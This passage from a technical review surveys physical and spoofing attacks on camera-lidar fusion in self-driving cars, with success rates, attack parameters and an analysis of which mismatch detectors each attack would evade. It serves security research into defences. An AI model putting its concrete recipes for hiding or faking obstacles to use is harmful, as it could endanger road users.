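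½ − ½ tanh(μ(|u| − w/2)),

and the product over the three axes gives its membership of the cell. With distances in metres and μ at 100, a point 1 centimetre inside the wall counts as 0.88 and one 1 centimetre outside as 0.12. In a test on 20 scenes, the attack always succeeded with this value of μ, but only 75% of the time with μ at 10 and 60% with μ at 1,000. A likely reason is that a low μ blurs the cells, while a high one leaves a gradient only within about a millimetre of the walls.

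### Printable and effective from many positions

The penalty R keeps the surface smooth by discouraging neighbouring vertices from moving in different directions. It reduced the share of the cone's faces that cut through other faces from 89% to 14%, and the attack still succeeded every time. Simplifying the mesh as well brought the share below 1%, but the success rate fell to 92%.

Averaging over positions keeps the shape effective as the car approaches. At distances of 5 to 35 metres, the two networks missed the cone about 96% of the time, compared with 80% for a cone optimised without averaging. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour takes about 3.4 seconds to get from 35 metres to 7 metres away, which is 34 frames at ten frames a second. On average, it would detect the cone optimised with averaging in one or two of those frames, and the other cone in about seven. A tracker may discard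 one isolated detection as a false alarm, but it is unlikely to discard seven detections.

### Results with rendered and printed objects

Cao and colleagues tested two lidar networks from Baidu's Apollo driving system and two camera networks, Apollo's own and YOLOv3. They inserted objects into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, with ε set to 2 centimetres. Both networks in each lidar-camera pair missed the cone and a bench in every scene, and a child's toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes. Toy cars optimised against one pair worked on the other pairs about 75% of the time.

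| Test | Detections of normal object | Detections of adversarial object |
|---|---|---|
| Cone rendered into KITTI scenes | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Printed 75-centimetre cube, lidar on a real car | 84 of 99 frames | 1 of 108 frames |
| Printed miniature cone, camera and lidar | 19 of 20 positions | 2 of 20 positions |

In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone in all 100.

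The physical tests were more limited than the simulated ones. The test on the real car used only the lidar and an older network. The miniature test used both sensors, but at full scale its 20 positions would lie within a 40-centimetre square, 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. Cao and colleagues give 7 metres as the braking distance from 25 miles an hour, so the miniature test does not show whether a printed cone stays hidden as a car approaches.

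### An object on the roof

In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) optimised the colour as well as the shape of an object that sits on a car's roof and is meant to hide the car. They trained one object per network on the whole KITTI training set, so that the same object would work in many scenes, and tested it on 3,769 other scenes. They rendered the object into the data and did not print it.

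The attack targeted two kinds of system. Frustum-PointNet first finds cars in the image and then examines only the lidar points in those regions. EPNet combines features from both sensors inside one network. The table gives the share of cars that each system detected before the attack but missed under it.

| Attack | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Lidar only | 34.2% | 5.9% |
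| Image only | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

A car counted as detected only if the predicted and true boxes had an intersection over union above 0.7, so for some of the "hidden" cars, the detector found the car but drew its box inaccurately. This matters most for Frustum-PointNet, which always reports a car in each region it examines. The plain sphere already "hid" a quarter of the cars from this model, so the optimised object added about 31 percentage points, compared with 58 for EPNet.

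Against EPNet, an optimised shape in plain grey did little better than the sphere, so most of the effect came from colour. A separate lidar network might still have found many of the cars, and comparing its output with EPNet's could have raised an alarm.

### Hiding a car from radar too

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a defence, but warned that a change of shape might affect radar too. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) then hid a parked car from all three sensors. They used two small boards, each with a printed pattern that affects the camera and a metal surface that deflects radar. The boards also add lidar points near the car, and the boards' position affects the lidar network much more than their size does.

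In road tests, drones held the boards in place while a test car approached from 30 metres to 5 metres. Without the boards, each sensor detected the parked car in at least 97% of frames. With them, the lidar detected it in 4% of 351 frames, the camera in 7% and the radar in none.

| Distance | Lidar | Camera | Radar | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–15 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15–10 m | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
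| 10–5 m | 9% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The attack worked despite placement errors of about 15 centimetres and 12 degrees. It also worked without drones, with the boards disguised as an advertisement and a roof sign on the parked car. When Zhu and colleagues fed the drone test results into Apollo, its planner failed to stop in time in both scenes.

The table also suggests that comparing the sensors' outputs would have given grounds for an alarm between 10 and 5 metres. In that range, the lidar and camera detection rates add up to 25%, and at least one sensor detected the car in 24% of frames, so they rarely detected it together. In about 23% of frames, one reported a car that the other missed. But Zhu and colleagues consider 10 metres close enough to cause a collision. Beyond 15 metres, all three sensors missed the car, so their outputs agreed.

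### Physical limits

A physical object gives the attacker much less freedom than a digital perturbation. The rooftop mesh has 162 vertices, each with three coordinates and three colour values, so the attacker can adjust 972 numbers, compared with about 1.4 million when using PGD on a KITTI image. The object's colours affect only the camera, but any change in its shape affects both sensors, so a change that helps fool the lidar network may make the object easier for the camera network to recognise.

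Printing also limits these attacks. Cao and colleagues did not change colour because unusual colours attract attention and are hard to print accurately. Zhu and colleagues had to allow for how printers and cameras distort colours. Resolution was less of a problem for the miniature cone, because the printer was precise to 0.38 millimetres and a 2-centimetre change at full size is 3 millimetres in the model. A full-size cone would need an industrial printer.

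The lidar samples the object sparsely. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* that neighbouring beams in the 64-beam model used for KITTI are a third of a degree apart in the upper half and half a degree apart in the lower half. Half a degree is about 6 centimetres at 7 metres. A third of a degree is about 17 centimetres at 30 metres, so a cone 1 metre high gets only about six rows of points at that distance. The beams miss fine detail in the shape. But sparse data also make the object harder for the network to recognise, which may be why Zhu and colleagues' attack worked best at a distance.

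Newer detectors also use earlier frames, which may show the object more clearly than the current one. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) optimised traffic cones against three such detectors, including a version of BEVFusion that reads nine earlier lidar scans along with the current one. It calculated the cone's lidar points for each scan from the car's position at that time. For a camera network that carries a memory from frame to frame, the attack worked better when the gradient also passed through that memory. The cones suppressed detection in all three networks, but only when software inserted them into nuScenes data.

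### What a mismatch detector would see

None of these attacks was tested against a mismatch detector, so the table below is inference. It assumes that a real object is in the road and that the attacked networks miss it.

| Detector | What it compares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei monitor, *Cal or No Cal?* | Image and lidar features at each position | No alarm, because outlines and distances match |
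| AION | Images and scans over time | No alarm, because the object appears in both streams at the same moments |
| Odd-one-out fusion | Features of the image, lidar depth and stereo depth | No alarm from a contradiction, but perhaps one from unusual features |
| AD² | Camera views and successive frames | No alarm from a contradiction, because all views show the same object |
| Edge detector | Edges in the image, depth map and segmentation | An alarm only if the missing outlines lower the average enough |
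| Qualcomm detector | Boxes and segmented objects from one image | An alarm only if the segmenter finds the object and few others are in view |
| Camera boxes against lidar boxes | Outputs of two sensors' networks | An alarm only if one network still finds the object |

The first four detectors compare the sensor data or features computed from them. The Huawei monitor's network learned from ordinary streets, so an unusual shape might raise its score slightly around the object, but a small local rise would barely change the average over the scene. A camera slightly out of position would probably raise this monitor's score more than a cone that neither perception network can detect.

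The last three compare outputs, so the result depends on whether the networks make the same mistakes. In Cao and colleagues' attack they do, because the attack counts as successful only if both the camera and lidar networks miss the object. Comparing camera boxes with lidar boxes would reveal no disagreement about the cone in any of the 100 scenes, because neither set includes the cone. The Qualcomm detector might do better, because nobody optimised the cone against its segmenter. The segmenter did find the printed stop sign that the object detector missed.

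Some physical attacks affect the camera and lidar networks differently. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) presents a coloured rooftop object that appears geometrically consistent in camera and lidar data. When Zhu and colleagues tried this kind of object on 100 KITTI scenes, the camera network detected the car in 1% of them and the lidar network in 51%. In at least half the scenes, the lidar network reported a car that the camera network missed. Comparing the two networks' outputs could have caught the attack in those scenes, although the raw data would have been consistent.

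### How an extra check narrows the choice of shapes

Let F be the set of shapes within ε that both networks miss at every required position. A mismatch detector with alarm score M and threshold τ leaves the attacker with

F′ = { S in F : M(S) < τ at every position }.

F′ can't be larger than F, but it may be the same size. If M compares raw data, almost every shape in F should pass. If M compares camera boxes with lidar boxes, every shape in F passes as far as this object is concerned, because the object is already missing from both lists. M removes many shapes only if it depends on something the attack has not yet defeated, such as a segmenter or a second lidar network.

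Cao and colleagues' attack already used nearly all the movement it was allowed. With ε at 2 centimetres, each vertex could move by up to 6 centimetres in total along the three axes, and the average was 5.92. Lowering ε to 1 centimetre cut the success rate from 100% to 93%, and lowering it to half a centimetre cut it to 76%. An extra condition might also lower the success rate. The attacker could respond by allowing larger changes, but people would notice those more easily.

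However, the attacker needs only one shape. Random bumps of about the same average size fooled both networks in 8% of scenes, a search without gradients succeeded in 9%, and the gradient attack (PGD) succeeded in all of them. A check that made usable shapes ten times rarer might stop an attacker who tries random shapes but still fail against PGD.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, show how further conditions enter such a search. They look for a pedestrian-like object that a camera detector and a camera-lidar fusion detector both miss. The attacker sees only the final boxes and confidence scores. A language model edits text descriptions of the object, another program turns them into a three-dimensional shape, and the search minimises

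L_attack + α L_natural + β L_views.

The second term is low when the object is pedestrian-sized and points sampled from its shape have an embedding close to those of real pedestrians in nuScenes scans. The third favours objects that work equally well from several angles. An attacker could add a mismatch score as another term. The second term already resembles one, since it uses a network to compare the object's shape with those of pedestrians. Li and colleagues report high success rates on nuScenes with these terms included, but they rendered the objects at a fixed distance and changed only the viewing angle.

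Their attack term also avoids some of the wasted effort that Bryniarski and colleagues described. For a detector with confidence s and decision threshold θ, it is

max(s − θ, 0).

If θ is 0.3, confidences of 0.25 and 0.05 both give a loss of zero. Once a detector is fooled, lowering its confidence further doesn't reduce the loss, so the search can focus on the other detector or the remaining conditions.

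Another way to shrink F is to retrain the networks. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to depend less on the places where added objects do the most damage, which lowered the attack's success rate from 94% to 50%. Cao and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on adversarial objects and lowered the success rate to 69%.

A check could also compare the lidar points directly with the final list of objects. Moving a cone's surface by 2 centimetres still leaves a metre-high cluster of points in the lane that matches no reported object. A simple geometric rule could flag that cluster without recognising it as a cone. This check remains untested against these attacks, and the rule would have to ignore spray, exhaust fumes and overhanging branches, or the car would brake for them.

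## False signals sent to camera and lidar together

A real object automatically produces matching camera and lidar data, but an attacker who sends false signals has to create the match. The easiest way is to falsify one sensor's data so that it matches a real object seen by the other. The frustum attack does this by adding false lidar points at the wrong distance that line up with a real car in the camera image. *Cross-Modal Phantom* simulates an attacker who forges both the camera and lidar data.

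### False points in line with a real car

A camera records the direction of a surface but not its distance. The hypothetical camera used earlier, with focal lengths of 700 pixels and its centre at (600, 180), placed a point 20 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right and 1 metre down at column 670, row 215. A point 30 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right and 1.5 metres down gives

u = 700 × 3/30 + 600 = 670

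v = 700 × 1.5/30 + 180 = 215

which is the same pixel. Multiplying all three coordinates by the same factor never changes the pixel. The places where an object could be, given its box in the image, therefore form a pyramid that spreads out from the camera. This is the object's frustum.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car but at a different distance. When a fusion system looks for the lidar points that belong to the car in the image, it also finds the false ones. In one example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 genuine points. Adding 20 false points about 7 metres behind it made Frustum-PointNet report the car at the false position instead of the real one.

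The attacker in this study cannot tamper with the camera and knows nothing about the networks. They need only the rough position of a real car and the ability to add at most 200 lidar points.

### Results on eight perception systems

Hallyburton and colleagues first tried placing false lidar points without regard to the camera image. Attack success rates were generally below 5% against three of the four fusion networks in this test. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, probably because nearly 40% of its detections on clean KITTI data are already false.

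The frustum attack worked on all three lidar-only networks and all four fusion networks. In more than 75 million simulated attacks, the attacker could create a false object near almost every car between 15 and 60 metres away. The only exception was that its success rate dipped against Frustum-ConvNet at 40 to 60 metres. At 35 metres, the attacker could also make about half of the real cars disappear from the output of every network except EPNet.

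These are upper limits, because a car counted as vulnerable if any tested combination of distance and number of points worked, and an attacker on the road cannot try them all on the same frame. But the attack doesn't need much precision. The smallest number of points that worked averaged below 20 for nearly all the networks, and randomly scattered points did about as well as points copied from the outlines of real cars.

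Hallyburton and colleagues also simulated attacks over several frames to find out whether the tracker would accept the false objects. In one, the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections within two seconds and predicted a collision about a second later. In another, one second of false points made the car ahead appear to pull away, which could lead adaptive cruise control to speed up towards it.

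The eighth system was Baidu's Apollo, which braked hard for a false object in a driving simulator. Hallyburton and colleagues altered recorded simulator data, ran Apollo on it and replayed the resulting commands. They also controlled the distance of the false points in a test with real hardware, but the lidar and the spoofing device were both stationary.

### What the camera can still tell about distance

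Existing defences against lidar spoofing did poorly. CARLO rejects objects that too many laser beams seem to pass through, but at least 92% of the frustum attacks still worked against it. ShadowCatcher looks for objects without a proper lidar shadow behind them. On the four fusion networks, 58% to 90% of the attacks got past it, and it rejected most genuine objects.

LIFE is closer to a mismatch detector. It matches objects and feature points between camera and lidar, and uses learned predictions to judge whether each sensor's data are reliable. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE against the frustum attack, but they argue that it would fail because it compares the sensors in the image plane, where the false points are consistent with the camera image. They also cite LIFE's designers, who acknowledge that it misses false points behind or very near real objects.

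The image contains indirect evidence of distance. For the hypothetical camera, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 63 pixels at 20 metres and 42 pixels at 30 metres. If the camera is 1.65 metres above a flat road, the wheels meet the road about 19 pixels higher in the image at 30 metres than at 20 metres. A network that estimates depth from one image can learn such cues, so it could detect the mismatch when a car that looks 20 metres away has lidar points at 30 metres.

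Two cameras give more direct evidence. If they are half a metre apart, a point's position differs between the two images by 17.5 pixels at 20 metres and by 11.7 pixels at 30 metres. That change of almost 6 pixels should be easy to detect. At 60 and 70 metres, the shifts are 5.8 and 5.0 pixels, so the same 10-metre error changes the shift by less than one pixel. A stereo check should therefore be much better at catching false distances for nearby objects.

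In *WARNING*, a Duke University article about the attack, Hallyburton calls stereo cameras "more likely to be a reliable consistency check", but says nobody has sufficiently validated software for deciding whether stereo and lidar data agree, or what to do if they don't. Yang and colleagues' odd-one-out network compares lidar depth with stereo depth, but they trained it on PGD perturbations, so it may not react to a few dozen displaced points.

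### Forging both halves

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan imagines an attacker who, without using a real car, projects a pattern that the camera records as a pedestrian or a car and sends signals that put a matching cluster of points in the lidar scan. Khan simulated the attack without building hardware, using a program that pasted a picture of an object into the KITTI image and added a point cluster at the corresponding place in the scan, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car carrying the sensors.

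An attack succeeded if the network reported an object of the right class at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

| False object | Successful attacks | Success rate | Average confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

The fake pedestrians only just passed the confidence threshold. Their median confidence was 0.56, so raising the threshold to that level would have removed about half of them, along with some real ones.

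The 85.5% success rate is good evidence that the network detects realistic false objects as real, but weak evidence that agreement between the camera and lidar contributed. The network was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as lidar-only. Khan describes a version that attaches image features to each lidar point, but does not report a test with only the scan or only the image altered. If the false points alone succeeded 85% of the time, the altered image would have added almost nothing.

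The simulation also leaves out most of the physical difficulties of a real attack. In their review of attacks on driving perception, Khan and colleagues describe a similar simulation and list what it omits. Projected light weakens and blurs with distance, strong light can saturate the camera, and car cameras filter out most of the infrared light that an attacker would need to stay invisible to people. The lidar signals must arrive at exactly the right moment to produce points at the right distance. Khan and colleagues claim only that the fusion system would be vulnerable if an attacker could produce these outputs.

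### How much 50 milliseconds matters

The review's threat model assumes that the attacker can align the two false signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. This range is not a measured limit.

At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels 0.83 metres in 50 milliseconds. Suppose the attacker uses both signals to fake a car 20 metres straight ahead, and one signal is 50 milliseconds late. The distance is then wrong by 0.83 metres, but the false car's width in the image changes only from 63 to about 66 pixels because, as in the frustum attack, the error is along the line of sight.

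An attacker could time the signals loosely on a straight road but would need to be more precise on a bend. A car that turns at 20 degrees a second rotates by one degree in 50 milliseconds, so a timing error of that length moves the false object about 12 pixels sideways. An error of 10 milliseconds moves it only 2.4 pixels.

AION would probably not notice either error, because almost everything in the images and scans would still be genuine and correctly timed.

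### What lidar spoofing has achieved on a road

In 2019, having too few spoofed points seriously limited lidar attacks. Cao and colleagues found that a real car returned many more points, over a much wider angle, than their spoofed signals did. When they replayed those signals without optimising them, Apollo never reported an obstacle.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked the lidar of a car approaching at 60 kilometres an hour, from up to 110 metres away. Earlier attacks on moving vehicles had worked at speeds of up to 5 kilometres an hour and distances of up to 15 metres. The team hid a pedestrian from two lidars and added a false wall to the scans of a third. One of the two lidars that missed the pedestrian has pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether returning pulses match the ones the lidar sent.

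The table shows the results at 60 kilometres an hour. The figures without an attack come from separate runs, and the comparison treats an attack as successful whenever the detector misses the pedestrian.

| Distance | Ordinary lidar: pedestrian missed (without attack) | Fingerprinting lidar: pedestrian missed (without attack) | Average points in false wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 85% (50%) | 27% (68%) | 410 |
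| 10–20 m | 85% (0%) | 72% (50%) | 676 |
| 20–30 m | 96% (0%) | 50% (51%) | 1,016 |
| 30–40 m | 100% (0%) | 87% (47%) | 897 |
| 40–50 m | 100% (11%) | 100% (30%) | 623 |
| 50–60 m | 100% (6%) | 100% (0%) | 248 |

Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at this speed as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. With the ordinary lidar, the pedestrian therefore stayed hidden for almost all the time in which the car could still have stopped.

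With the fingerprinting lidar, the attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres. At shorter range, the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. It did so as often as under attack at 20 to 30 metres, and more often than under attack below 10 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker attack at short range to their device failing to detect the lidar's pulses in some scans, but the detector's poor performance on clean data also makes the short-range figures hard to interpret.

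Speed did not noticeably weaken the attacks that hid the pedestrian. The type of lidar mattered more. Adding a false object requires a lidar with a predictable scan, and many newer models defeat this method by varying the timing of their pulses. Adding a false object is therefore harder on these lidars than hiding a real one.

The false wall also changed in ways a real one would not as the car approached. A real surface returns roughly four times as many points when its distance halves, so a wall with 1,016 points at 25 metres should have about 2,800 at 15 metres if it stays in view. The spoofed wall had 676. The angle it covered shrank from 10.4 degrees at 25 metres to 6.6 degrees at 15 metres. If these angles are horizontal, the wall narrowed from about 4.6 metres to 1.7 metres.

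Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle driven by the open-source system Autoware. It hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden and, in another test, stopped for a false wall. Because of safety concerns and limited space, these tests ran at no more than 5 and 15 kilometres an hour respectively. The vehicle detected objects with lidar alone, and the researchers did not attack a camera in any of their experiments. The experiments therefore show that the lidar half of a coordinated attack is feasible under some conditions, on a flat, straight road.

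Hiding an object may also require a more sustained attack than faking one. A false wall that appears for a few frames can cause hard braking, but *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that an attack that removes lidar points leads to a collision only if it is highly continuous and keeps working until the car is close to the object.

### Attackers inside the vehicle

An attacker who changes the data after the sensor has recorded it does not have to aim at a moving car or compete with sunlight. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who has compromised one sensor, for example through its supplier or a software update. A Trojan is a hidden malicious change that stays inactive until something triggers it. Because the Trojan is inside the sensor, the false data would pass a check of any cryptographic signature added afterwards.

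This attacker sees only the data from their own sensor, does not know which networks the car uses, and may not know where on the car the sensor is mounted. They have to alter the data in real time and keep to the sensor's format. A lidar in its ordinary mode reports at most one point per beam direction, normally returns at least a certain number of points, and sends data at regular intervals. The car can check these properties without a neural network.

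Hallyburton and colleagues found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety because the fusion systems relied mainly on lidar for three-dimensional positions. Attacks on the lidar alone could cause emergency braking or collisions. An earlier version of the study, *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy* (2023), reports that when Apollo used lidar-based perception, attackers who did not know what was around the car caused one of these outcomes in every case.

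They also tested two defences. A monitor that measures disagreement between the sensors cut the success rate of attacks that create false objects to below 20%. The other defence tracks objects separately in the lidar data and in the output of a camera network that estimates distance, then combines the tracks. It reduced safety-critical incidents to below 5% across all the attacks. This defence was designed partly to counter the frustum attack, so its result suggests that distance cues in a single image are useful in practice.

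Both defences depend on camera data that has not been tampered with. *What Would Trojans Do?* does not consider an attacker who controls both sensors, but Khan's simulation comes close to modelling one. Khan wrote the false object directly into the image and the scan, so the 85.5% figure applies better to an attacker with access to both data streams than to one at the roadside. Two Trojans would need the sensors' relative positions and would have to coordinate their changes. An attacker on the network that carries both streams could do this in one place.

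### What a convincing match requires

A mismatch detector could test a false object in several ways. The table is inference from the geometry and the published attacks.

| Property | What genuine data look like | Where the published attacks fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Lidar points land on the object in the image, at a distance that suits its size and its contact with the road | Frustum points land on the right pixels but at the wrong distance |
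| Density | The number of points falls with the square of the distance | The spoofed wall lost points as the car approached |
| Edges | Distances jump where the outline in the image is | A partial frustum attack leaves two distances inside one outline |
| Occlusion | A solid object blocks the beams that would hit things behind it | Khan describes adding points to a scan without removing the ones behind them |
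| Persistence | The object moves and grows consistently in both sensors | Khan tested single frames |

Low point density is not a fully reliable sign of a false cluster, because a real car mostly hidden behind another also returns few points. This may be one reason the networks accept such sparse clusters behind other cars. The false cluster in the frustum example had only 20 points, whereas a car with 238 points at 25 metres would have about 145 at 32 metres.

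An occlusion check could expose Khan's false objects without a learned detector. This lidar reports only one point per beam direction, so a scan should not contain both a point on the false pedestrian and a point on the wall behind it in the same direction. A real spoofing signal may avoid this conflict by overpowering the genuine echo, and an attacker inside the lidar could replace the wall's distance with the false pedestrian's.

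The Huawei monitor compares positions and edges, so it should respond to the two distances inside one outline. However, a few dozen false points would barely change its average over the scene, so it would have to score each region separately. The attack could be harder to detect if an attacker who had compromised the lidar moved every point on the car from 20 to 30 metres. The outline would still match the image, and the monitor's shallow layers might not detect that the car is too large for its new distance.

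An attacker who controls both streams could in principle get all five properties right. A detector that compares only those two streams would then find no contradiction, however well trained it was. It would need evidence from a source the attacker does not control, such as a radar or a second lidar. An attacker outside the car has a much harder task, because each property depends on signals that change as the car moves.

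The frustum study and the studies by Khan and by Sato and colleagues did not test a learned pixel or timing check. The argument about LIFE is untested, and the disagreement monitor was tested only against attackers who controlled one sensor. Khan's 400 scenes would be a convenient first test for the Huawei monitor and *Cal or No Cal?*, especially with extra versions that alter only the image or only the scan. If a detector flagged those versions but missed the ones where image and scan were altered to match, the forged agreement would have fooled it. If it missed all three, the false objects might be too small to affect its score.
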